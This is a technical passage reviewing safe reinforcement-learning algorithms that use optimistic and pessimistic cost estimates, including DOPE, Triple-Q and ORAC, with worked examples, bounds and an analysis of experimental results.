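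OptCMDP solves a large linear program before every episode, so Efroni and colleagues also analyzed two versions that need less computation and use Lagrange multipliers, as most deep learning methods do. For these they could bound only a weaker total, in which episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it. If an agent alternates between 3 above the limit and 3 below it, this total returns to zero every two episodes, but the agent's violation as defined above grows by 3. An oscillating multiplier can produce this pattern by switching the agent between a shortcut and a detour. Efroni and colleagues believe the weaker result is due to the method and not just their proof, but they leave open whether a stronger one can be proved.

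The same choice arises with *stochastic thresholds*, where the agent has to estimate the limit. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) presents a single algorithm that can use either a pessimistic or an optimistic estimate of the limit. It recommends the optimistic estimate for tasks that need a lot of exploration or have loose limits, and proves that with this estimate, regret and violation still grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

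### Pessimism with a known safe policy

A total violation that grows as $\sqrt{K}$ may be acceptable for a budget but not for collisions. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed that their algorithm, OptPess-LP, avoids violations altogether, with high probability, if it knows in advance a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose expected cost $d_0$ is strictly below $d$.

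At first, the intervals are so wide that even $\pi_0$ has a pessimistic cost above the limit. The agent runs $\pi_0$ anyway, and the data narrow the intervals. Once the pessimistic cost of $\pi_0$ falls below the midpoint between $d_0$ and $d$, the agent runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. All of these policies are safe if the intervals are valid.

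The difficulty is in the regret. The best policy may look too costly, so the agent can't simply assume that the policy it picks looks at least as good as the best one. The proof uses the mixing from the opening example. It combines the best policy with $\pi_0$, giving the best policy the largest share that the pessimistic limit allows. This mixture is available to the agent, but earns less than the best policy alone. A large enough bonus for uncertain rewards makes up the difference:

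$$\text{cost penalty} = (1+SH)\,b, \qquad \text{reward bonus} = (1+SH)\left(1+\frac{4H}{d-d_0}\right)b$$

where $b$ is the basic interval width for that state and action. With episodes of 10 steps and a slack of 2, the reward bonus is 21 times the cost penalty. With a slack of 0.1, it is 401 times as large. The less room the agent has to try things, the more strongly the algorithm must push it to use that room.

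The regret of OptPess-LP grows as

$$\frac{H^3}{d-d_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with $K$. Its growth in $K$ is the same as for OptCMDP, but the factor $1/(d-d_0)$ is new, and makes the bound useless if the known policy is barely safe.

### Why the policies in DOPE are safe

OptPess-LP's reward bonus proved too weak in practice. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) tested the algorithm, which had no published experiments, and found that it stayed on its starting policy for very long stretches. Their algorithm, DOPE, keeps the reward bonus and the pessimistic cost, but also lets the agent choose the most favorable transition probabilities within their intervals, as OptCMDP does.

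This seems to undermine the pessimism, because favorable transitions can make a dangerous policy look safe. The proof that it doesn't takes only a few steps. For a given policy and the transitions chosen by the planner, let $\hat V_c$ be the estimated cost of an episode, $\eta$ the uncertainty about the costs of individual steps, and $\epsilon$ the uncertainty about transitions. DOPE accepts the policy only if

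$$\hat V_c + \eta + \epsilon \le d$$

Suppose the planner estimates a policy's cost at 3.4, then adds a penalty of 0.6 for uncertain step costs and 0.9 for uncertain transitions. The sum is 4.9, so the policy meets a limit of 5. If the transitions were as the planner assumed, the true cost would be at most $3.4 + 0.6 = 4.0$, because the errors in the step costs total at most 0.6. Replacing the assumed transitions with the real ones can add at most 0.9, so the true cost is at most 4.9. The penalty for uncertain transitions is therefore large enough to offset how much the planner lowered its cost estimate by choosing favorable ones.

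The guarantee holds in all episodes at once, with a probability the designer sets. DOPE's regret bound is also smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$.

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on a ring of three states and on a media-streaming problem, averaging 20 runs. In the streaming problem, a device tries to keep its buffer from running empty while using an expensive fast connection in at most half of the steps. OptCMDP learned fastest but went well over the limit on both problems. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded it, and DOPE's regret reached $\sqrt{K}$ growth much sooner. Both started from a policy that used a fifth of the allowed cost. Bura and colleagues computed this policy from the true problem, which a real agent doesn't know. Less cautious starting policies lowered regret moderately.

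Still, the bounds on how many episodes the agent spends on the starting policy are large even for very small problems. The ring has three states, two actions, episodes of 6 steps and a slack of 2.4. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is about 29,000 episodes for OptPess-LP and 4,050 for DOPE. These are worst-case bounds with different hidden constants, so the comparison is rough.

### Starting without a safe policy

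If no safe policy is known, the agent has to accept some excess cost at the start, but it can make up for this later by aiming below the limit. Liu and colleagues do this in a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires the cost of some safe policy but not the policy itself. The agent uses the optimistic cost estimate but replaces the limit $d$ with $d - \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

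Over $K$ episodes, the errors from optimism and the margins $\epsilon_k$ each add up to roughly $\sqrt{K}$. The margins are large enough to cancel the growing part of the errors, so the total excess stays below a constant however long the agent runs. But low-cost late episodes can offset harmful early ones in this total. The constant can also be very large, because the proof requires $\epsilon_k$ to fall below half of the slack. By the formula for $\epsilon_k$, this takes more than four million episodes in the three-state ring.

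*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduces Triple-Q, which is closer to the actor-critic methods used with neural networks because it never estimates transition probabilities. It learns one value function for reward and another for a *utility* that must stay above a threshold $\rho$. Subtracting a cost between 0 and 1 from 1 turns it into a utility. Both value functions receive a bonus for rarely visited actions, so the agent is optimistic about cost as well as reward.

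A running total $Z$, the "virtual queue", plays the part of the Lagrange multiplier. After each block of $K^{0.6}$ episodes, the algorithm updates it by

$$Z \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; Z + \rho + \epsilon - \bar{C}\right)$$

where $\bar C$ is the average estimated utility over the block. The agent then picks the action that maximizes the reward value plus $Z/K^{0.2}$ times the utility value. The small extra demand $\epsilon$ is the pessimistic part, and it makes $Z$ grow even when the agent only just meets the threshold.

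The regret of Triple-Q grows as $K^{0.8}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, $K^{0.8}$ is about 63,000, while $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000. Wei and colleagues prove "zero constraint violation" only when $K is large enough, and only for the total across episodes, where episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset episodes that violate it. For a problem the size of the ring, $K$ must exceed $10^{17}$, even leaving out a logarithmic factor that raises the number further. The proof doesn't cover the version they built with neural networks.

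| Algorithm | Cost estimate | Growth of regret | Excess cost | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | optimistic | $\sqrt{K}$ | grows as $\sqrt{K}$, no cancellation | nothing, if some policy meets the limit |
| OptPess-LP | pessimistic | $\sqrt{K}/(d-d_0)$ | none in any episode | a safe policy and its cost |
| DOPE | pessimistic | $\sqrt{K}/(d-d_0)$ | none in any episode | a safe policy and its cost |
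| OptPess-PrimalDual | optimistic, with a margin | $\sqrt{K}/(d-d_0)$ | total stays below a constant, with cancellation | the cost of some safe policy |
| Triple-Q | optimistic, with a margin | $K^{0.8}$ divided by the slack | total of zero for very large $K$, with cancellation | nothing, if some policy has slack |

Only the two algorithms that start from a known safe policy guarantee that every episode stays within the cost limit. Bura and colleagues consider such a policy necessary for this guarantee, because an agent with no knowledge could break the limit in its first episode.

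### Optimism to choose the goal, pessimism to choose the route

A Mars rover looking for interesting rocks could use the optimistic estimate to decide where exploring is worthwhile and the pessimistic one to decide where it may drive. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) takes this approach. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, assumes each place on a map has an unknown safety level $g$ and requires $g$ to stay at or above a threshold $h$ at every step. This requirement is stricter than a limit on an episode's expected cost.

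The agent starts from a few places that it knows to be safe. It also knows a constant $L$, the most that the safety level can change per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is the lower confidence bound on safety at a certified place $s'$, the agent can consider another place $s$ safe when

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert \ge h$$

For example, if the lower bound is 0.9 above the threshold and $L$ is 0.3 per meter, everything within 3 meters is safe. The agent must also be able to reach the new place from its certified area and return without crossing uncertain ground.

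A second set uses upper bounds and contains every place that might still be safe. The agent never enters a place merely because it belongs to this set. It looks for certified places next to ones that might be safe, goes to the certified place whose safety level is most uncertain, and takes a measurement there. When the remaining uncertainty is low enough, it stops expanding the certified area and starts collecting reward optimistically within it.

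Murali and colleagues prove that the CoLSafe-MDP agent stays safe at every step with high probability. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, it found nearly three times as many safe places as an earlier method, without a safety violation. It was also much faster. The earlier method estimates safety with Gaussian processes, which need about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as much data. CoLSafe-MDP uses a weighted average of nearby measurements, and each new measurement changes only a few stored sums.

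This works only if the agent can infer danger from a distance. In Safety Gym, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. If we set $g$ to 1 in free cells and 0 in hazards, with $h = 0.5$, then $L$ must be at least 1 per cell. Even if the robot knows the value of a free cell exactly, the lower bound for its neighbor is $1 - 1 = 0$, which is below $h$, so the robot could never certify a new cell. The method also needs a finite map and a known result for every action, so it doesn't extend directly to a robot with continuous actions and unknown dynamics.

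*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses optimism to choose a policy and pessimism to check it, but allows continuous states and actions. Before each episode, its algorithm selects the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. It runs that policy if a pessimistic estimate of its total reward so far, including the coming episode, stays above a fixed share of what a known baseline policy would have earned, and otherwise runs the baseline.

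Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and the agent must keep 90% of that. Each baseline episode adds 1 to a reserve. A new policy with a pessimistic value of 2 falls 7 short of the required 9, so the agent can try it after seven baseline episodes. The constraint is on reward rather than a separate cost, and it permits one very bad episode if the reserve is large enough. It would suit a shop that can't afford a bad month better than a robot that must avoid every collision.

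The pessimistic estimate comes from old data. The algorithm weights each stored trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old ones were. Each weight is a product of the ratios at every step, so if there was one old policy and the new one is 10% more likely to take each recorded action, a trajectory of 100 steps has a weight of about 13,800. The algorithm caps the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biased. Daoudi and colleagues prove that the constraint holds throughout learning, with high probability, if the possible policies don't differ too much in the trajectories they produce.

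### A critic that overestimates danger

Neural networks can be pessimistic without an ensemble. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a single critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. The critic $Q_C$ minimizes

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{buffer}}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_C(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

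where $y$ is the usual Bellman target. The second term is ordinary critic training. The first lowers the predicted danger of actions in the buffer and raises it for actions that the current policy would choose. When the policy chooses the same actions as the buffer contains, the two parts cancel. The critic therefore overestimates danger mainly where the policy is moving away from its data.

The policy is trained against this critic with a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent also uses the critic to screen actions during data collection. It samples an action and resamples if the estimated danger is above a threshold. In practice, it draws 100 candidates and takes the least dangerous one below the threshold, or the least dangerous overall if none is below. Taken literally, this rule gives the threshold no effect, since the agent takes the candidate with the lowest estimate either way. It also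 makes the agent more cautious than the threshold alone would require, which could slow exploration.

In tests with a simulated robot arm, a four-legged robot and two navigation tasks, the method reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier methods and earned at least as much reward. One comparison method, which used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty, also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training. A stricter limit on failures slowed the growth of reward, as theory predicts.

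The bound on failures is more fragile than it looks. If $\chi$ is the allowed probability of failure, the probability for each new policy is, with high confidence, at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates, $\delta$ caps the change in policy at each update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected failures from following the new policy for one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the fraction inside the brackets is about 0.14, and the factor in front multiplies it by 100, so without any overestimate the bound would be above 14. A bound on a probability is informative only below 1, so the critic's overestimate $\Delta$ would have to be at least 0.13 or so to make it useful. Nothing guarantees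 that a neural network will overestimate by the right amount.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues report quite a few failures even with $\chi = 0$, and attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. They also point out that an agent cannot avoid every failure if it learns about danger only from a signal that it has failed.

### Optimistic and pessimistic worlds

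*Model-based* methods train a network to predict what the environment will do, then train the policy on its predictions. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduces LAMBDA, which samples five versions of this network from an approximate distribution over its weights. It runs the policy in each version, then uses the highest reward and the highest cost among the five.

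Suppose the five models predict rewards of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 26, and costs of 12, 15, 19, 24 and 31. The cost limit is 25. The average predicted cost, 20.2, is within the limit, but LAMBDA uses the highest reward, 26, and the highest cost, 31, so the penalty on cost rises. These two values can come from different models, so the agent may train on a combination that no single model predicts.

This combines optimistic reward with pessimistic cost, as OptPess-LP does, but the theory assumes that the true environment is among the plausible models. Five samples from an approximate distribution can't guarantee that. If all five models fail to predict a hazard, the highest predicted cost won't include it.

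As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, in which the robot sees only small camera images. It was the only method in the main comparison whose policies met the cost limit on all six tasks at evaluation, and it usually needed far fewer steps than the others. It didn't learn to push a box to its goal, which they attribute to the robot's limited view in that task. A version that averaged the five models' estimates instead of taking the maximum produced less safe policies that got less reward.

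Pessimism didn't noticeably reduce the final reward on several tasks. Without any penalty on cost, LAMBDA earned about the same reward on three of the easier navigation tasks and on a harder one with more hazards. These tasks apparently have safe policies that are nearly as rewarding as the unsafe ones, and pessimism didn't stop the agent from finding them. Pessimism could reduce the reward in a task where the only good route looks dangerous.

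LAMBDA's results on cost during training were less impressive. It incurred about as much cost per step as the baseline methods, so any reduction in total cost came mostly from learning in fewer steps. As et al. leave safety during learning as an open question, and suggest giving the world model prior knowledge of which states are costly.

### The guarantees that remain with neural networks

None of the proofs of zero violation carries over to ordinary actor-critic training. They need intervals that contain the true cost with a known probability. Visit counts provide such intervals in a tabular problem, but disagreement among three networks doesn't. If the true cost in the opening example is 8, it lies above the upper bound of 7.16. The pessimistic agent, which picks the doubtful action 58% of the time, then has an expected cost of about 5.5 and breaks the limit. A larger $\beta_c$ would cover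 this case, but no value of $\beta_c$ helps when all critics predict zero because their training data contains no collisions.

The proofs also assume that the agent finds the exact best policy for its current estimates. Deep learning methods instead update a neural network in small gradient steps, so the policy that collects data may be far from the best one. They also usually start from random weights, so they lack the known safe policy. A designer could supply a hand-written controller as the baseline, but someone would then have to verify its cost.

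The results with weaker conditions are easier to apply. The bound for conservative safety critics holds for neural networks if we can measure how much the critic overestimates, and the check against a baseline holds for continuous policies if the reweighted estimates are accurate. Early in training, when a violation is most likely, the agent's own data may be too sparse to confirm either condition.

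With deep learning, then, pessimism about cost tends to make an agent more cautious, by an amount that depends on its critics, and optimism no longer has the $\sqrt{K}$ limit on total harm. ORAC is optimistic when it collects data, using a lower bound on cost to choose exploratory actions, but it trains its target policy with a pessimistic estimate. Whether this causes less harm than being pessimistic throughout depends on how far the exploration policy can move from the target policy and how accurate the cost critics are as it explores.

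## Shifting actions toward high reward and low worst-case cost

ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic) keeps WCSAC's critics, CVaR limit and training updates, and changes only how the agent picks actions while collecting data. McCarthy and colleagues designed it for cases like the gap the agent has barely tried, where WCSAC overestimates the cost of a safe route and so never takes it.

### One step of data collection

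In each new state the actor outputs a mean $\mu_T$ and a covariance $\Sigma_T$. The agent then does the following:

1. It computes an upper bound on reward from two reward critics, as Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC) does: $\hat Q_r = \mu_r + \beta_r\,\sigma_r$, where $\mu_r$ is their mean and $\sigma_r$ is half the gap between them.
2. It computes a lower bound on each quantile of cost. For quantile $k$, the bound is $\hat q_k = \mu_k - \beta_c\,\sigma_k$, with the mean and standard deviation taken across the cost critics.
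3. It averages the bounds in the upper tail to get an optimistic CVaR, $\hat Q_c$.
4. It computes a weight for cost from the current Lagrange multiplier, $\bar\lambda = \max(0,\ \lambda - (d - \hat Q_c))$.
5. It differentiates the combined objective at the target policy's mean, $g = \nabla_a\left[\hat Q_r - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_c\right]_{a=\mu_T}$.
6. It shifts the mean along this gradient:
$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\,g}{\|g\|_\Sigma}$$
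7. It draws an action from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_E$ and covariance $\Sigma_T$, carries it out and stores the transition.

The next state gets a new exploration policy. Training then proceeds as in WCSAC, without the optimistic bounds.

Two formulas printed in the ORAC paper are wrong and need correcting in any implementation. The formula for $\sigma_r$ is missing a square, so the two deviations cancel and the uncertainty is always zero. The formula for CVaR sums the tail quantiles without accounting for the number of quantiles. With 32 quantiles and a tail of one half, it gives 32 times the average of the tail quantiles.

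Step 5 must also treat the cost weight as a constant. The weight depends on the action through $\hat Q_c$, so differentiating through it would in effect add $\hat Q_c$ to the weight. With a weight of 0.5 and an optimistic cost of 4.5, the cost gradient would be ten times as large as it should be.

Steps 2 and 3 are the level-by-level calculation that gave lower bounds of 1.09 for the gap and 2.77 for the crossing with the moving obstacle. ORAC therefore explores the gap more readily than the crossing, although their average estimated costs are equal.

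On most tasks McCarthy and colleagues use the linear form of CVaR. Step 3 then becomes

$$\hat Q_c = b + \frac{1}{\alpha K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat q_k - b)_+$$

where $\alpha$ is the tail share, $K$ is the number of quantiles and $b$ is the threshold. The algorithm draws $b$ from a distribution that it learns, and the policy and critics take $b$ as an extra input. For the gap, the four lowered quantiles are 0.79, 0.91, 1.03 and 1.15, and a threshold of 0.97 gives 1.09 again. But if $b$ is 1.5, every quantile lies below it. The estimate is then simply 1.5 and the cost gradient is zero, so the agent follows reward alone. Lowering the quantiles makes this more likely.

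The direction of the shift depends heavily on the cost weight. Suppose the policy's standard deviation is 0.1 for turning and 0.2 for driving. The gradient of the reward bound is 1 for turning and 4 for driving. The gradient of the cost bound is −2 for turning and 3 for driving, so turning reduces cost and driving increases it. With a cost weight of 1, the combined gradient is 3 for turning and 1 for driving. If $\delta = 4$, the mean then moves by 0.33 in turning and 0.44 in driving. With a cost weight of 0, it moves by 0.05 in turning and 0.79 in driving, and the robot accelerates almost straight ahead.

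### Published settings and the length of the shift

McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC on a small maze called GuardedMaze, two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium (a later version of Safety Gym), and CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent manages a building's energy use.

| Setting | GuardedMaze | Safety-Gymnasium | CityLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about reward, $\beta_r$ | 3 | 4 | 4 |
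| Optimism about cost, $\beta_c$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shift $\delta$ at the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost critics | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Initial value for $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Units in each hidden layer | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| Tail share for CVaR | 0.05 | 0.5 or 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 5 million | 3 million |

Each cost critic has 32 quantiles. The learning rate is 0.0003 for the actor and critics and 0.0005 for $\lambda$. Each batch has 256 transitions from a buffer of one million. The initial values for $\lambda$ are slightly ambiguous because the table may list a free parameter $x$ instead of $\lambda$ itself. Yang and colleagues keep WCSAC's multiplier positive by computing it as $\log(\exp(x)+1)$. If the table lists $x$, a value of 0 means that $\lambda$ starts at 0.69.

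The shift $\delta$ starts at 4 and falls linearly to 0 over training. McCarthy and colleagues describe it as a bound on the KL divergence between the two policies, but their formula has $\delta$ where OAC has $\sqrt{2\delta}$. As printed, the formula moves the mean by $\delta$ standard deviations of the policy, so the initial shift is four standard deviations and the initial KL divergence is $4^2/2 = 8$. OAC's formula with a KL bound of 4 would give an initial shift of about 2.83 standard deviations.

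Four standard deviations is within the range that worked for OAC. Ciosek and colleagues settled on 6.86 with one training update per environment step and 3.69 with four updates. They kept the shift constant, whereas ORAC's falls to two standard deviations halfway through training and to zero at the end, when ORAC explores just as WCSAC does.

Early in training, the policy usually has a large standard deviation, so the shift is large in absolute terms. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a shift of four standard deviations moves the mean to 2. Soft Actor-Critic implementations commonly squash actions into the range from −1 to +1 with a hyperbolic tangent, which turns 2 into 0.96. The agent then takes a nearly maximal action in whatever direction the untrained critics' gradient points.

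### The weight on cost

The multiplier $\lambda$ changes slowly and is the same in every state. The cost weight $\bar\lambda$ adjusts it to the current state, so that cost counts more when the optimistic estimate is over the limit and less when it is under.

In the earlier example with three critics and a limit of 5, the optimistic estimate is 2.84, which is 2.16 below the limit. If $\lambda = 1$, the formula gives $1 - 2.16 = -1.16$, which is clipped to 0, so the agent shifts its action toward higher reward without regard to cost. With the pessimistic estimate of 7.16, the weight would be $1 + 2.16 = 3.16$. The choice of bound therefore leads to very different exploration for the same action, limit and multiplier.

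The rule comes from Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced CAL. CAL trains its policy on the *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a squared penalty to the usual linear one:

$$Q_r - \lambda\,(Q_c - d) - \frac{c}{2}\,(Q_c - d)^2$$

Here $c$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Differentiating with respect to $Q_c$ gives $-\left[\lambda - c\,(d - Q_c)\right]$, so the effective weight on cost is $\max(0,\ \lambda - c\,(d - Q_c))$. Wu and colleagues explain that this brings the policy back quickly when it crosses the limit, and prevents needless caution when the policy is within the limit but $\lambda$ has not yet decreased.

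One of ORAC's two changes to this rule is to replace CAL's upper bound on cost with a lower bound, so uncertainty makes the exploration policy less careful instead of more careful.

ORAC also leaves out $c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ measures reward per unit of cost, while $d - \hat Q_c$ is an amount of cost, so subtracting one from the other gives a result that depends on the units of cost. For example, if the limit is 5, the optimistic cost is 4.5 and $\lambda$ is 1, the weight is 0.5. If cost in the same task is measured in units a tenth as large, the limit becomes 50, the optimistic cost 45, and the multiplier for the same trade-off 0.1. The formula then gives $0.1 - 5$, which clips to 0, so cost is ignored. With units ten times as large as the original ones, the weight is $10 - 0.05 = 9.95$, which is equivalent to 0.995 on the original scale, nearly twice the original weight.

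In CAL's formula, a designer can compensate by adjusting $c$. If costs are ten times as large, $c$ should be divided by 100. The weight is then $0.1 - 0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$, which gives the same trade-off as before.

The scale of cost differs a lot between ORAC's tasks. The limit of 10 over 400 steps in the navigation tasks corresponds to a discounted limit of 2.46, while the limit of 720 over 720 steps in CityLearn corresponds to about 100. If the optimistic cost is 10% below the limit, the formula subtracts 0.25 from $\lambda$ in the navigation tasks and 10 in CityLearn. Unless $\lambda$ is large, cost in CityLearn therefore either has no effect on the shift or, when it is slightly above the limit, dominates it.

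This dependence on scale may partly explain why ORAC is hard to transfer. Li and colleagues wrote their own implementation because the original code was not available. The published settings worked for navigation, but they found no suitable settings for their driving and speed-limit tasks, where performance was quite unstable. They don't identify the cause, and they built a modified version on their own critics for those tasks. A cautious implementer would restore $c$ and set it for each task, or scale costs so that the discounted limit is similar across tasks.

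### The guarded maze

The clearest evidence for ORAC comes from GuardedMaze, which Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their version, a guard watched the short path in 20% of episodes and demanded a payment averaging 32 points, which came out of the agent's reward. McCarthy and colleagues turned the payment into a separate cost and added a cost to the long path.

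The agent starts at a random point in the lower left quarter of the maze. It observes only its two coordinates and uses two continuous actions to control its movement, one for each axis. Each of the first 32 steps gives a reward of −1, later steps give 0, and reaching the goal gives +16. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

The short path runs through a block that has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the agent can't see whether the guard is there. The long path runs through a block that always has a cost of 4. The limit of 5 applies to CVaR at 0.05.

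With a guard probability of 0.15, the short path has an average cost of $0.85 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 20 = 4.7$. With a probability of 0.10 the average is 3.8. Both are under the limit, so an agent that limits only the average can take the short path. But the worst 5% of episodes on that path all include a guard, so its CVaR is 20. (The short path is cheaper than the long one on average only if the guard probability is below about 0.11, so it is slightly more expensive in the first setting.)

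McCarthy and colleagues trained each method ten times at each guard probability:

| Guard probability | Method | Runs that found the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | 0% | – |
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | 0% | – |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

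Soft Actor-Critic with a multiplier took the short path every time, as expected. Across both settings, ORAC found the long path in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20. If the two methods were equally likely to find the long path, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

The step counts are weaker evidence. McCarthy and colleagues conclude from them that ORAC converges faster, but they count every failed run as 500,000 steps. Excluding failed runs, WCSAC needed about 180,000 steps at a guard probability of 0.15, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. At 0.10, WCSAC needed 250,000 and ORAC about 204,000. This comparison isn't entirely fair to ORAC either, because WCSAC's successful runs may have been the ones with a lucky start. But it suggests that ORAC's advantage is finding the long path more reliably. The evidence that ORAC finds the path sooner is mixed.

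### Why WCSAC gets stuck

When WCSAC fails in the maze, it tends to take neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimating the cost of the long path, though they don't report the critics' estimates from failed runs.

An agent that avoids both paths in the maze never reaches the goal, but it loses at most 32 points, even though the episode lasts 100 steps, and it incurs no cost. The long path is better, with a reward of at least −16, but an agent that believes this path's cost is above 5 has reason to avoid it. *Return Capping* (2025) found a related effect in the original maze, where the cap on step penalties means that never reaching the goal gives a better CVaR than taking the short path. With Greenberg and colleagues' numbers, the payment on the short path averages about 76 in the worst 5% of episodes, compared with the 32 points an agent loses by staying away.

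Greenberg and colleagues gave a different explanation for similar failures. Their learners applied CVaR to the return and so trained only on the worst episodes, which never included a successful trip along the long path. They call this *blindness to success*. It can't fully explain WCSAC's failures, because WCSAC maximizes average reward and applies CVaR only to cost, so a successful trip along the long path enters its training data if the agent makes one.

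ORAC makes the trip more likely. Suppose the two cost critics estimate the long path's worst-case cost at 5 and 9. The mean is 7, so WCSAC treats the path as over the limit. ORAC subtracts $\beta_c$ times half the gap between the estimates, so with $\beta_c = 2$ its optimistic cost is $7 - 2 \times 2 = 3$. As long as $\lambda$ is at most 2, the cost weight is zero and the agent heads for the goal. Each trip has a cost of 4, so both critics' estimates move toward 4. The target policy, which trains on the ordinary CVaR estimate, can then take the long path too.

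The same optimism can also send the agent past the guard. If the critics estimate the short path's worst-case cost at 2 and 20, the optimistic cost is $11 - 2 \times 9 = -7$, which is impossible because costs are never negative. The agent takes the short path until it has met the guard often enough for the critics' estimates to agree. With a guard probability of 0.10, it meets the guard on one in ten crossings on average, which may partly explain why both methods did worse when the guard was rarer.

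In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner and did not explore the long path enough, so McCarthy and colleagues also added a bonus of +1 in a cell in that corner to draw agents along the path. They don't specify whether the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, but an implementation should presumably give it only once per episode. If the agent received it at every step, waiting in that cell would yield more reward than reaching the goal.

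WCSAC had the same bonus and number of cost critics, so the comparison is fair in that respect. However, ORAC may have gained more from the bonus because it shifts its actions toward higher estimated reward. The experiment therefore shows that ORAC is better at following a weak reward signal through a region of uncertain cost, but not that it would have found the long path without that signal.

The maze also does not show how much of the gain came from optimism. Unlike WCSAC, ORAC shifts the mean and uses optimistic bounds to choose the direction. McCarthy and colleagues did not test a version with $\beta_r = \beta_c = 0$, which would still shift toward high estimated reward and low estimated cost but would not favor uncertain actions. A similar test of OAC suggested that a directed shift alone accounted for most of any gain on four of five tasks.

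### Changing the optimism and the number of critics

McCarthy and colleagues varied three settings on PointButton1, the navigation task with moving obstacles. They ran the main settings ten times and the others only four times. The limit on CVaR at 0.5 is 10.

| Settings | Reward | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ORAC, main settings ($\beta_r = 4$, $\beta_c = 1$) | 13.9 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |
| $\beta_c = 0.5$ | 14.0 | 14.3 ± 4.3 |
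| $\beta_c = 1.5$ | 13.8 | 10.3 ± 6.7 |
| $\beta_r = 2$ | 13.6 | 11.7 ± 1.5 |
| $\beta_r = 5$ | 14.0 | 13.5 ± 1.8 |
| WCSAC | 14.2 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |

Reward hardly changed, while the tail cost varied by almost half. Less optimism about cost made the final policy less safe, perhaps because the agent collected less data on actions whose cost it was unsure of. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that optimism may improve the policy's cost once $\beta_c$ is above some threshold. With $\beta_c = 1.5$, the variation between runs was too large to tell whether further optimism helps or hurts.

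Optimism about reward seems to work best at an intermediate level. At $\beta_r = 2$, the policy earned slightly less reward than at 4 and did not meet the limit. At 5, it earned slightly more than at 4 but exceeded the limit by a third.

Only the main settings met the limit. If McCarthy and colleagues chose them for their results on this task, the 9.6 probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A practitioner with a new task would also have to search for good settings, and every trial run would incur cost.

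The number of cost critics has no consistent effect. Each figure in the table below is the CVaR that the agents had to keep under 10, measured at 0.5 in the middle columns and at 0.25 in the last two.

| Cost critics | WCSAC, limit at 0.5 | ORAC, limit at 0.5 | WCSAC, limit at 0.25 | ORAC, limit at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
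| 8 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 |

With the limit at 0.5, ORAC's tail cost rises from 9.9 to 14.6, falls to 9.6 and rises again to 14.1 as the ensemble grows. If more critics gave a better measure of uncertainty, and a better measure led to safer policies, the tail cost should fall or level off. WCSAC's results vary about as much, although it doesn't use disagreement between critics to explore. Much of the pattern is therefore probably variation between runs, or an effect of the ensemble on training rather than on exploration.

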